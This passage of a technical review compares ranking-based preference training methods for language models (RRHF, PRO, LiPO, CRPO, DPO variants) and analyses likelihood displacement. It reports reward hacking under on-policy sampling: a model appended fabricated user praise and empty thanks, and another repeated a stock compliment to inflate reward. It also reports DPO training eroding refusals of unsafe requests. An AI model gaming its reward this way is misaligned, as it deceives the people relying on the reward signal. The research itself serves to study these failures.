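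RRHF training also made likelihood a better guide to quality. Yuan and colleagues measured how often a model gave the higher average log likelihood to the reply that people had preferred. Alpaca did so in 45 per cent of cases, below chance, and in 46 per cent after PPO training. After RRHF the figure was 62 per cent, close to the reward model's 68 per cent.

### Learning the best of n samples

Yuan and colleagues compared each trained model with the candidates it had learned from. In every setting without repeated sampling, the trained model's average reward came close to the average reward of the best candidate in each list.

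| Starting model and candidates | Average candidate | Average best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, own samples and dataset replies | −2.26 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca, own samples and dataset replies | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Either model, dataset replies only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |

An RRHF model therefore writes in one attempt an answer about as good as the best of its training candidates, which is why Yuan and colleagues call the method a best-of-n learner. The candidates seem to limit how good the model can become, whatever the starting model. The bottom row is the strongest evidence for this: LLaMA, Alpaca and a version of Alpaca with extra fine-tuning all reached the same reward from the same two replies, even though LLaMA and Alpaca differ greatly in ability.

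The match is only approximate. The candidates and the test replies answer different prompts, and the software cut off test replies after the first turn but left the candidates whole. The paper's formula for the finding is also slightly wrong. It takes the maximum of the sources' average rewards, which for four samples from one model is that model's average. The measurements agree with the average of each list's maximum, which is higher.

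Once a model reliably writes answers near the top of its former quality range, their quality varies less. Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca in three rounds, each time collecting new candidates from the latest model. The standard deviation of the candidates' rewards fell from 0.66 in the first round to 0.57 in the second and 0.56 in the third. Two of the six candidates were the same dataset replies in every round, so the spread among the model's own answers probably shrank more.

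A narrower spread of rewards doesn't necessarily mean less varied text, because ten answers can earn the same score whether they are near-copies or differ in content and wording. Yuan and colleagues measured only the rewards, so their result is consistent with a loss of output diversity but doesn't demonstrate one.

### Borrowing answers from stronger models

If the best candidate answer limits how much a model can improve, collecting answers from a better model can raise that limit. Yuan and colleagues did this to build Wombat, a general chatbot. For about 46,000 prompts, they collected five answers each: two from ChatGPT and one each from an InstructGPT model, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four scores served as the reward.

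On a test set of 80 questions, Wombat scored 616 points against Alpaca's 567. It also beat a stronger baseline, an Alpaca model fine-tuned directly on ChatGPT's answers, by 612 to 574. ChatGPT beat Wombat by 669 to 548, mainly because it was better at logical reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF easily outperforms SFT, but the comparison supports this only loosely. According to the project's code repository, GanjinZero's *Wombat* (2023), the SFT model started from plain LLaMA, whereas Wombat started from Alpaca, which had already been through one round of instruction training. ChatGPT also judged a set of answers that included its own. If its judgements were biased towards them, Wombat's training would have been closer to plain imitation of ChatGPT than the method's description implies.

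### Sampling from the model as it learns

The other way to get better candidates is to draw them from the model as it improves. Repeated rounds raised Alpaca's reward modestly, from −1.02 after one round to −0.96 after two and −0.94 after three. People who compared the first two versions preferred the second in 10 of 100 cases, never preferred the first, and called the rest ties.

The reward of the best candidates rose much faster, from −0.95 to −0.65, because some of them contained extra text that the reward model scored highly. After finishing its reply, the model would generate a question about whether the reply had been harmless and helpful, followed by an enthusiastic yes from the user. Yuan and colleagues removed this text before grading the trained model's replies, which is why the model no longer seemed to keep up with its best candidates.

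Full on-policy sampling made this much worse. When Yuan and colleagues refreshed the sampling model every 32 training steps, the reward quickly climbed to 0.34, far above anything else in the study, but perplexity rose from about 15 to 63.78. The replies they read were friendly phrases with no content, such as "That sounds great! I appreciate your help", followed by more thanks and offers of further help.

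The formulas suggest why fixed candidates had prevented this. With a fixed list, the model trains only on answers already collected, and the ranking loss falls to zero once the model ranks them correctly. With fresh samples, any reply that exploits a flaw in the reward model goes to the top of the list. The SFT term, which normally keeps the model close to good text, then trains it to copy that reply, making similar replies more likely in the next samples.

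Perplexity revealed the problem here, but it doesn't always. In a second experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive ones. On-policy RRHF reached a near-perfect score of 0.99, and perplexity stayed at 32, the same as with fixed candidates. But the model repeatedly added "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" to its reviews. Perplexity didn't reveal this because it measures fluency, and the repeated sentence is ordinary English.

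Yuan and colleagues corrected the dialogue model's problem by adding PPO's KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The reward was then −0.86, better than PPO and all the versions with fixed candidates, and the perplexity was 19.76. The KL penalty did more harm to the film-review model, whose score dropped to 0.64 with a coefficient of 0.1, below the 0.86 that RRHF achieved with fixed candidates.

This fix requires a reference model in memory, a reward model that scores replies throughout training, and a coefficient to tune. RRHF was designed to avoid these requirements, and Yuan and colleagues recommend the version with fixed candidates for developers with limited resources. However, the dialogue results suggest that this version gives up some quality.

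### PRO: the best answer against all the others

RRHF breaks a list into pairs and treats each pair separately. Song, Yu and colleagues, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, argued that this wastes information and compared each answer with everything ranked below it. Their method, PRO, uses the same average log likelihoods as RRHF. With the answers numbered from best to worst, its ranking loss is

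$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}$$

The fraction is a softmax over answers instead of tokens. For $k=1$, it is the probability of picking the best answer from the whole list. Each later term drops the previous best answer and gives the probability of picking the best of the rest, until only one is left. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model for a list of two. PRO also includes an SFT term on the best answer.

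The table shows how strongly each of the two ranking losses, without the SFT term, pushes an answer's average log likelihood up or down in the earlier example.

| Answer | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Full (best) | +1 | +0.66 |
| Vague | −1 | +0.05 |
| Evasive (worst) | 0 | −0.71 |

RRHF corrects the one pair that is out of order and does not adjust the evasive answer. PRO widens every gap, including those between answers already in the right order. It lowers the vague answer for ranking below the full one and raises it for ranking above the evasive one, and these two effects nearly cancel. Most of PRO's downward pressure falls on the worst answer.

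Continually training against bad text can also damage the model. When Song and colleagues removed the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term from the training loss, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference replies, fell from 21.5 to 9.9.

PRO has a second safeguard against pushing too hard. There is little reason to push against the vague answer if a reward model scores it almost as highly as the full one, so Song and colleagues multiply each lower-ranked answer's $p_i$ by the difference between its reward and that of the top answer in the comparison. They multiply the top answer's $p_k$ by the largest of these differences. In the example, the rewards of the vague and evasive answers are 0.4 and 0.7 below the full answer's. When the full answer is compared with both, the push against the vague answer falls from 0.38 to 0.17, while the push against the evasive one falls only from 0.28 to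 0.19.

This adjustment made little difference while the SFT term was present, and on one of three datasets results were slightly better without the adjustment. With both the adjustment and the SFT term removed, the model collapsed. On lists of three with an added Alpaca answer, BLEU fell from 22.1 to 2.1 and the reward from 58.7 to 32.3.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the Helpful and Harmless data and graded the results on a scale from 0 to 100, using a different reward model from the one used for ranking. They started with the original pairs of answers, then added a third answer to each pair from either Alpaca or ChatGPT.

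| Method | Original pairs | Third answer from Alpaca | Third answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| PPO-based RLHF | 48.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

PRO came first on two of the three datasets and finished just behind DPO on the third. With ChatGPT's help, it nearly matched ChatGPT's score of 68.5. RRHF did worse than plain SFT on the best answer in both sets of three, which contradicts the ablation by Yuan and colleagues. The studies used different starting models and list lengths, which may explain the disagreement, but the benefit of RRHF's ranking loss is still less certain than the original paper suggests.

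Human judges rated PRO less favourably than GPT-4 did. They compared replies from the version trained on pairs with the preferred replies in the dataset, choosing PRO 22.5 per cent of the time and the dataset reply 21.25 per cent, and called the rest ties. On the same examples, GPT-4 chose PRO 55 per cent of the time and the dataset reply 41 per cent.

Song and colleagues then extended the lists to as many as five answers. Longer lists generally helped, but the gain depended heavily on which model wrote the extra answers. The first Alpaca answer brought a clear gain and further ones added little, while each additional ChatGPT answer improved the result. In the table, adding an Alpaca answer as the third in the list raised PRO's reward by 3.4 points, and using a ChatGPT answer instead raised it by another 9.3. Much of the apparent benefit of longer lists may therefore come from having a better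 top answer, as in RRHF.

Weak answers had some value too. A list of four with one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, an older and weaker OpenAI model, gave better results than a list with two from Alpaca. Song and colleagues think that varied bad examples show the model more of what it should avoid. They also tested a version of PRO that compares the best answer with the others but ignores how the others rank. It lost only 0.2 to 0.6 points of reward, so most of the benefit came from knowing which answer was best.

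### LiPO: weighting the pairs

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, noticed that alignment methods had rediscovered losses from learning to rank, a field that studies how to order lists such as search results. The prompt corresponds to the search query and the answers to the documents. DPO's loss matches one from 2005, the hinge loss in SLiC matches one from 2002, and PRO's loss matches one from 2008. Liu and colleagues class RRHF with SLiC because it splits its list of answers into pairs.

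Liu and colleagues mainly criticize the older losses for using only the order of the answers. Three answers with quality scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same training signal as three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order in the second set is nearly meaningless. PRO's reward-gap adjustment addresses this, but they tested PRO without it.

Their own method, LiPO-λ, applies DPO's logistic loss to every pair in the list and multiplies it by a weight:

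$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi$ is an answer's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is its current position when the model ranks the answers by DPO's measure, the change in log likelihood since the start of training. The first factor is large when the two answers differ in quality, and the second is large when their positions are far apart and one is near the top. The product of the two factors is how much a standard score for search results would change if the answers swapped places.

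If the rewards from the example are used as quality scores, and the model currently ranks the vague answer first, the full one second and the evasive one third, the weights are 0.24 for the full and vague pair, 0.19 for the vague and evasive pair, and 0.14 for the full and evasive pair. The largest weight goes to the mistake at the top of the list, where the vague answer is ranked above the full one. The full and evasive answers differ most in quality but get the least weight because they are adjacent at the bottom of the list.

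Liu and colleagues tested the losses on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter model compared them. The first two columns show how often Google's PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's output to the SFT target. The last two report human raters' choices of the best of three outputs, excluding ties.

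| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue | Human choice, summaries | Human choice, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting each quality score directly | 39.9% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Hinge with reference model | 67.2% | 42.1% | – | – |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce, as in PRO | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

Training the model to predict quality scores failed badly, so comparing answers is essential. But treating the list as a whole did not help by itself, since the Plackett–Luce loss did no better than DPO on pairs. This is weak evidence against PRO, because the tested version used DPO's scores instead of average log likelihoods and had no SFT term. LiPO-λ's advantage comes from its weights. Setting them all equal turns it into DPO, and holding either of their two factors constant also made the results worse.

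The size of that advantage is less certain. When PaLM 2-L judged the answers, the gain was clear in dialogue and barely measurable in summaries, but human judges found the larger gain in summaries. With an 11-billion-parameter language model, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO in dialogue shrank from 3.1 to 1.0 points. Liu and colleagues also tried lists of three answers ranked by people, where LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons and DPO 25.5 per cent. The test had only 155 prompts, so the difference amounts to two or three of them.

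Most of the losses performed better with lists of more than two answers, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. DPO also performed better when it used all the pairs in a list together instead of one at a time, so developers can benefit from ranked lists without changing the loss. However, doubling the length of a list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to label it. LiPO also collects all its answers before training, and Liu and colleagues left on-policy sampling for later research.

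### Ranked lists in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods often avoid the labelling cost by building lists whose order they know in advance. *LPOI* (2025) does this for models that describe images. It hides an important object in a picture, restores it in stages, and trains the model to rank the resulting images by how visible the object is. This needs no labels beyond ordinary preference pairs, and it made the models less likely to describe things that were not in the picture.

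Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, used translation for the same purpose. Models trained mostly on English often answer badly in other languages, or reply in English to a question in Korean. Lee and colleagues took 3,000 English preference pairs and had GPT-5 translate them, so that each prompt came with four answers. For a Korean prompt, the order is:

1. the preferred answer in Korean
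2. the preferred answer in English
3. the rejected answer in Korean
4. the rejected answer in English

Cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO) ranks a good answer in the wrong language above a bad one in the right language. It trains on this ranked list with a weighted loss from the same family as LiPO-λ's, plus supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in the target language.

The table gives results for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each figure is a length-corrected win rate, judged by GPT-5, against the same model after SFT alone. A figure below 50 per cent means that preference training made the model worse. CLO is an earlier method that always treats the answer in the target language as preferred and the English answer as rejected.

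| Language | SFT and DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 53.9% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 35.7% | 53.9% |

CRPO helped most in Swahili and Bengali, the languages in which models have seen the least text and where the other methods made Llama 3 worse. But with the older Llama 2, CRPO lost to plain SFT in both languages, and with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model it scored just below 50 per cent in Bengali. GPT-5 both translated the training data and judged the answers, but a separate reward model also rated CRPO's output highest in nearly every case.

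The weights mattered more in CRPO than in LiPO. Three weighting formulas all beat DPO, but when all pairs had equal weight, performance dropped noticeably and the model drifted back towards English. One explanation is that CRPO's list ranks answers by two separate criteria, the right language and good content, and equal weights don't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Training also needs more computation, because each step processes four answers.

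Lee and colleagues measured likelihoods as well as win rates. DPO widened the likelihood gap between preferred and rejected answers but left the likelihood of the preferred answers roughly at its SFT level. CRPO widened the gap and also raised the likelihood of the preferred answers. Its SFT term can't fully explain that rise, because CLO includes a similar term and produced no such rise.

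## When the preferred answer also loses probability

A ranking loss depends only on the gap between two log likelihoods. In the earlier SLiC example, the better summary started at −42 and the worse one at −41.5, and with a margin of 1 the loss reached zero at −41 and −42. The loss would also be zero if both fell, to −50 and −51. The model would then rank the pair correctly, but it would be about 3,000 times less likely to write the better summary than it was at the start ($e^8 \approx 2{,}981$).

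Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces both the loss and the average log likelihood of the preferred answers. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must gain what the preferred and rejected answers lose. The loss does not control which answers gain, so they may be rewordings of the preferred answer or mean the opposite.

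### A push that does not fade

Unlikelihood training and CRINGE barely push a token down once it has low probability, but SLiC-HF's hinge loss keeps pushing. Until the preferred answer's log likelihood exceeds the rejected answer's by the margin, each one-unit drop in the rejected answer's log likelihood lowers the loss by one unit, however low that likelihood already is. The table compares the resulting push on a token's logit with the push from the unlikelihood penalty.

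| Probability of the rejected token | Unlikelihood push | Hinge push, short of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The margin protects many rare answers. If the rejected answer is already much less likely than the preferred one, the hinge loss is zero and there is no push. A rare rejected answer gets the full push only if the preferred answer is about as rare, or rarer. That can easily happen when people or other models wrote both answers, or when the preferred answer is much longer.

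DPO lacks this protection. It measures only how much the preferred answer's advantage over the rejected one has grown since training began, so every pair starts with half the maximum gradient weight, even if the rejected answer is already a thousand times less likely than the preferred one. RRHF's ranking loss has no gradient once the two answers are in the right order, and until then it divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length.

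### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed how pushing down a token that already has low probability affects the other tokens. The most probable of the other tokens gains the most probability, as in unlikelihood training, but the downward push is close to full strength, unlike in unlikelihood training.

Suppose a model is answering the question about Australia's capital and is choosing the word after "It is". The preferred answer is "Canberra" and the rejected answer is "Perth". The third column of the table shows the result of one large step against "Perth" alone. The last column adds an equally large step in favour of "Canberra".

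| Next token | Before | "Perth" pushed down | "Canberra" also pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the third column, "Perth" loses less than 0.01, yet "Sydney" gains 0.09. The rest of that gain comes from "Canberra" and "Melbourne", which nobody had marked as bad. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they proved that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. They also found that the remaining tokens tend to lose more when the rejected token is less probable and when the distribution is more concentrated. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that similar negative pushes occur in machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget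 something, and in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in DPO. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the likelihood of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The preferred answers, the rejected answers and ChatGPT's rewordings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the likelihood of the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answers. Over eight passes through the data, the total log likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The model now put far more probability on what it already tended to write, regardless of quality. They suggest this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

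As a remedy, they ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than a normally trained one, winning 47 per cent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. The squeezing was also weaker, which supports their explanation.

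It can't be the whole explanation, though. In the last column of the table, the upward and downward pushes on "Sydney" cancel, and "Canberra" more than doubles. More generally, Razin and colleagues proved that for a single pair of one-token answers, the preferred answer can't lose probability if the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the context is the same, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ. In long answers, the contexts differ at every position after the first word where the two answers differ.

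### Similar answers, opposite meanings

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt gave the model a statement to agree or disagree with in a single word. After SFT on the preferred words, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen statement, and repeated this for ten statements. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability at any point in training, averaged over the ten statements.

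| Model | Preferred and rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo, 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma, 2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma, 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
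| Llama 3, 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no" and "never" |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to a variant such as "yes" is harmless, because the variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space. But when the preferred and rejected words meant nearly the same thing, words with the opposite meaning often gained probability.

The preferred answer can lose probability because of how a model computes logits. The model represents the context as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and each token has its own vector. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remainder may point towards a third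 token.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "No" is the preferred answer, "Never" is the rejected one, and the hidden vector starts at (−1, 2). The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 1), so one training step moves the hidden vector to (0, 3).

| Token | Vector | Logit, before → after | Probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 3 → 3 | 0.67 → 0.49 |
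| Never | (−2, 0) | 2 → 0 | 0.24 → 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 1 → 3 | 0.09 → 0.49 |

The first number represents agreement. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 1 to 3, as the loss requires, but "No" becomes less likely. In real training the token vectors also move, which counteracts the drop in the probability of "No" but does not always prevent it.

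For longer answers, the hidden vectors at every position matter. Razin and colleagues add them up over the preferred answer to get $H_w$ and over the rejected answer to get $H_l$, and compute

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity", and a higher score predicts more displacement, the drop in the preferred answer's probability. This was tested on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by training a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, chosen at different levels of the score. Each higher level gave a worse result for the preferred answers, although in the groups with low scores they still became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer that was longer than the preferred one.

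### Losing refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in a safety benchmark. A refusal counted as better than an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same kind. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of them.

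DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusing was the only goal of this training, so the drop was not a trade-off with helpfulness. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal to another moved probability to answers with the opposite meaning.

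Refusals also fell when the model was trained only on pairs in which both answers complied, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the pairs is expensive if people have to label them.

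### Spillover between pairs

Training on one pair also changes the likelihood of answers to other prompts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this with a single DPO training step. When the dataset held one pair, the preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the likelihood of unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. When the dataset held many pairs, one step made many of the preferred answers less likely.

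Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to similarity of meaning. If one pair's preferred answer resembles another pair's rejected answer, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's. Their single-pair result need not conflict with the one-word experiments, because they measured one step on whole answers, while Razin and colleagues recorded the largest fall over a whole run with deliberately similar words. Displacement can happen without a large dataset, but a large dataset can make it worse. Razin and colleagues also show theoretically that extra pairs can lower a preferred answer's likelihood even when they don't contradict it.

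### When displacement is harmless

Some displacement may be hard to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. The average change in log likelihood over answers drawn from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be above zero. If the preferred answers resemble what the reference model writes, perhaps because SFT has just trained it on them, almost any change to the model lowers their average likelihood.

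"Inevitably" is too strong, since DPO raised the likelihood of preferred answers in the groups with low CHES scores and left it roughly unchanged in the cross-lingual experiments described earlier. SFT is also not the only cause of displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it in models that had skipped SFT.

A fall in the likelihood of one long answer may make no practical difference. A summary with a log likelihood of −42 has a probability of less than one in a billion billion, so the model would almost never write exactly that text, before or after training. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many models' ability to do it. Displacement is more dangerous in mathematics, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

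The lost probability doesn't necessarily go to rewordings of the preferred answer. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, ChatGPT's rewordings lost probability even faster than the preferred answers did. But those rewordings are only a small sample of the possible good answers, so other good answers may have become more likely.

### What holds the preferred answer up in CRINGE, RRHF and SLiC-HF

The experiments described so far in this section used DPO, and Razin and colleagues repeated some of theirs with IPO. Neither method directly rewards a higher likelihood for the preferred answer. CRINGE, RRHF and SLiC-HF all include an SFT term, which can help keep that likelihood from falling, but they apply it to different texts.

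| Method | Text that SFT makes more likely | When the push against bad text weakens |
|---|---|---|
| CRINGE | Separate good examples | As the bad token becomes rare |
| RRHF | The highest-ranked candidate | When the pair is in the right order |
| SLiC-HF | A reference text | When the preferred answer leads by the margin |
| DPO | None | Gradually, as the lead since the start grows |

RRHF should protect its best candidate well. Razin and colleagues showed that an SFT term on the preferred answer never contributes to lowering that answer's likelihood, and in RRHF this term can far outweigh the ranking loss. But the term applies only to the best candidate. In the earlier example of a full, a vague and an evasive answer, the vague one should rank above the evasive one, yet no term directly keeps the vague answer's likelihood up. This matters little if the aim is to copy the best answer, but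 more if the other good answers are a source of variety.

SLiC-HF's anchor is less direct because, in the sample-and-rank version, the preferred answer is one of the model's own summaries, while the reference is usually a summary written by a person. Raising the likelihood of the reference helps the preferred answer only to the extent that the model treats the two as similar. The hinge also gives some protection because it switches off once the preferred answer has a small lead over the rejected one. The later versions with a reference model have no SFT term and usually require a larger lead, so they should be more exposed to displacement than the original.

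CRINGE relies mainly on its penalty, which fades as a token becomes rare and so should keep the squeezing effect small. The good examples often belong to other prompts, so they keep ordinary good text likely but don't support any particular alternative to a bad reply. Before the penalty fades, CRINGE can still move probability to a bad alternative, as it did with "Melbourne".

These are predictions from the formulas, and none of the studies discussed here tested them. Razin and colleagues' theory covers SLiC's hinge loss, and Ren and Sutherland derived its gradient, but neither team trained a model with that loss. Yuan and colleagues measured how often RRHF models gave the preferred reply the higher likelihood, which does not show whether that likelihood had risen or fallen. A simple test would be to record the average log likelihood of the preferred answers before and after training.

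### Adding a likelihood term or changing the data

The most obvious remedy is to add a term to DPO that helps keep the preferred answer likely. DPO+NLL adds ordinary SFT on the preferred answer (NLL stands for negative log likelihood). DPO-Positive adds a term that is active only while the preferred answer is less likely than it was at the start of training. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs by CHES score raised refusals more. The SFT term raises the probability of one refusal, but it doesn't stop DPO from lowering the probability of a similar one, and the two effects conflict.

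In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the two remedies. They trained Llama 3 with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and found that results got worse as the difference between the two answers' ratings shrank. Their method, MixDPO, first trains on the pairs with clear differences, then uses only SFT on the preferred answers from the close pairs, which make up about 7,400 of the 61,000 pairs. It beat DPO and several variants on three benchmarks judged by language models. Displacement is one plausible reason close pairs do harm under DPO. Another is that their labels are more often wrong.

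Large differences between answers also carry a risk. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. It argues that DPO still pushes their probability down too strongly. The best pairs may therefore contain answers that differ clearly in meaning, with a rejected answer that the model could still plausibly have written. Sampling both answers from the current model helps make the rejected one plausible, but it does not help make their meanings differ, as the refusal experiment showed.

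Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) could not choose more distinct pairs in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, because they were teaching models to use shorter names for things already mentioned, and their preferred and rejected texts often differed by a single phrase. Because of earlier reports of displacement, they replaced DPO with APO-zero, a loss that scores each answer's change in likelihood separately. Under this loss, lowering the preferred answer's log-likelihood from −42 to −50 would worsen its term, even if the rejected answer's fell further, from −41.5 to −51. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent over a game.

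### Changing the penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. For one prompt, the penalty belongs to a family of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$, where the model is unchanged. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible answers, because their probabilities must add up to one and so cannot all fall. But DPO's loss contains only the answers in the dataset, and Pipano and colleagues proved that the same loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only those answers. In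 the best solutions to that problem, every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, ends at no more than 37 per cent of its original probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward.

SquaredPO instead uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with $\beta$ divided by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ separately for each answer. If a preferred answer falls to a tenth of its starting probability, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large, which strengthens the pull back towards that starting probability.

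They trained Llama 3 8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the same model before this training.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO reduced displacement but did not eliminate it. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 per cent kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. Yet after one pass, when DPO already showed more displacement, it scored slightly higher than SquaredPO on general benchmarks. This is further evidence that moderate displacement can be harmless.

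SquaredPO's advantage was that it avoided damage from long training, but a developer could also avoid that damage by stopping DPO after one pass. SquaredPO barely improved on the starting model, though tuning might help because the experiments used standard DPO settings. Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty must be lowest at $t = 1$ or above to prevent displacement, but they did not prove that meeting this condition is enough to prevent it.

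### Weakening only the push against the rejected answer

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the balance between the two answers. It studies models that describe images, where the preferred and rejected answers often correctly name many of the same objects. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer can then make those correct words less likely too, and the model writes what usually appears in such descriptions rather than what is in the picture.

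ACPO keeps DPO's measure of reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, but multiplies the rejected answer's reward by

$$\alpha = \frac{r(y_w) - \tau}{r(y_l)}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The target $\tau$ grows with the combined length of the two answers. Suppose the target is 2, the preferred answer's reward is −0.5 and the rejected answer's is −2. The lead of 1.5 is below the target, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the loss works like DPO. If the rejected answer falls to −4, the lead passes the target and $\alpha$ drops to 0.63. At −8 it is 0.31. The push against the rejected answer thus fades while the preferred answer keeps its full weight. It disappears completely only if the preferred answer's own reward reaches the target.

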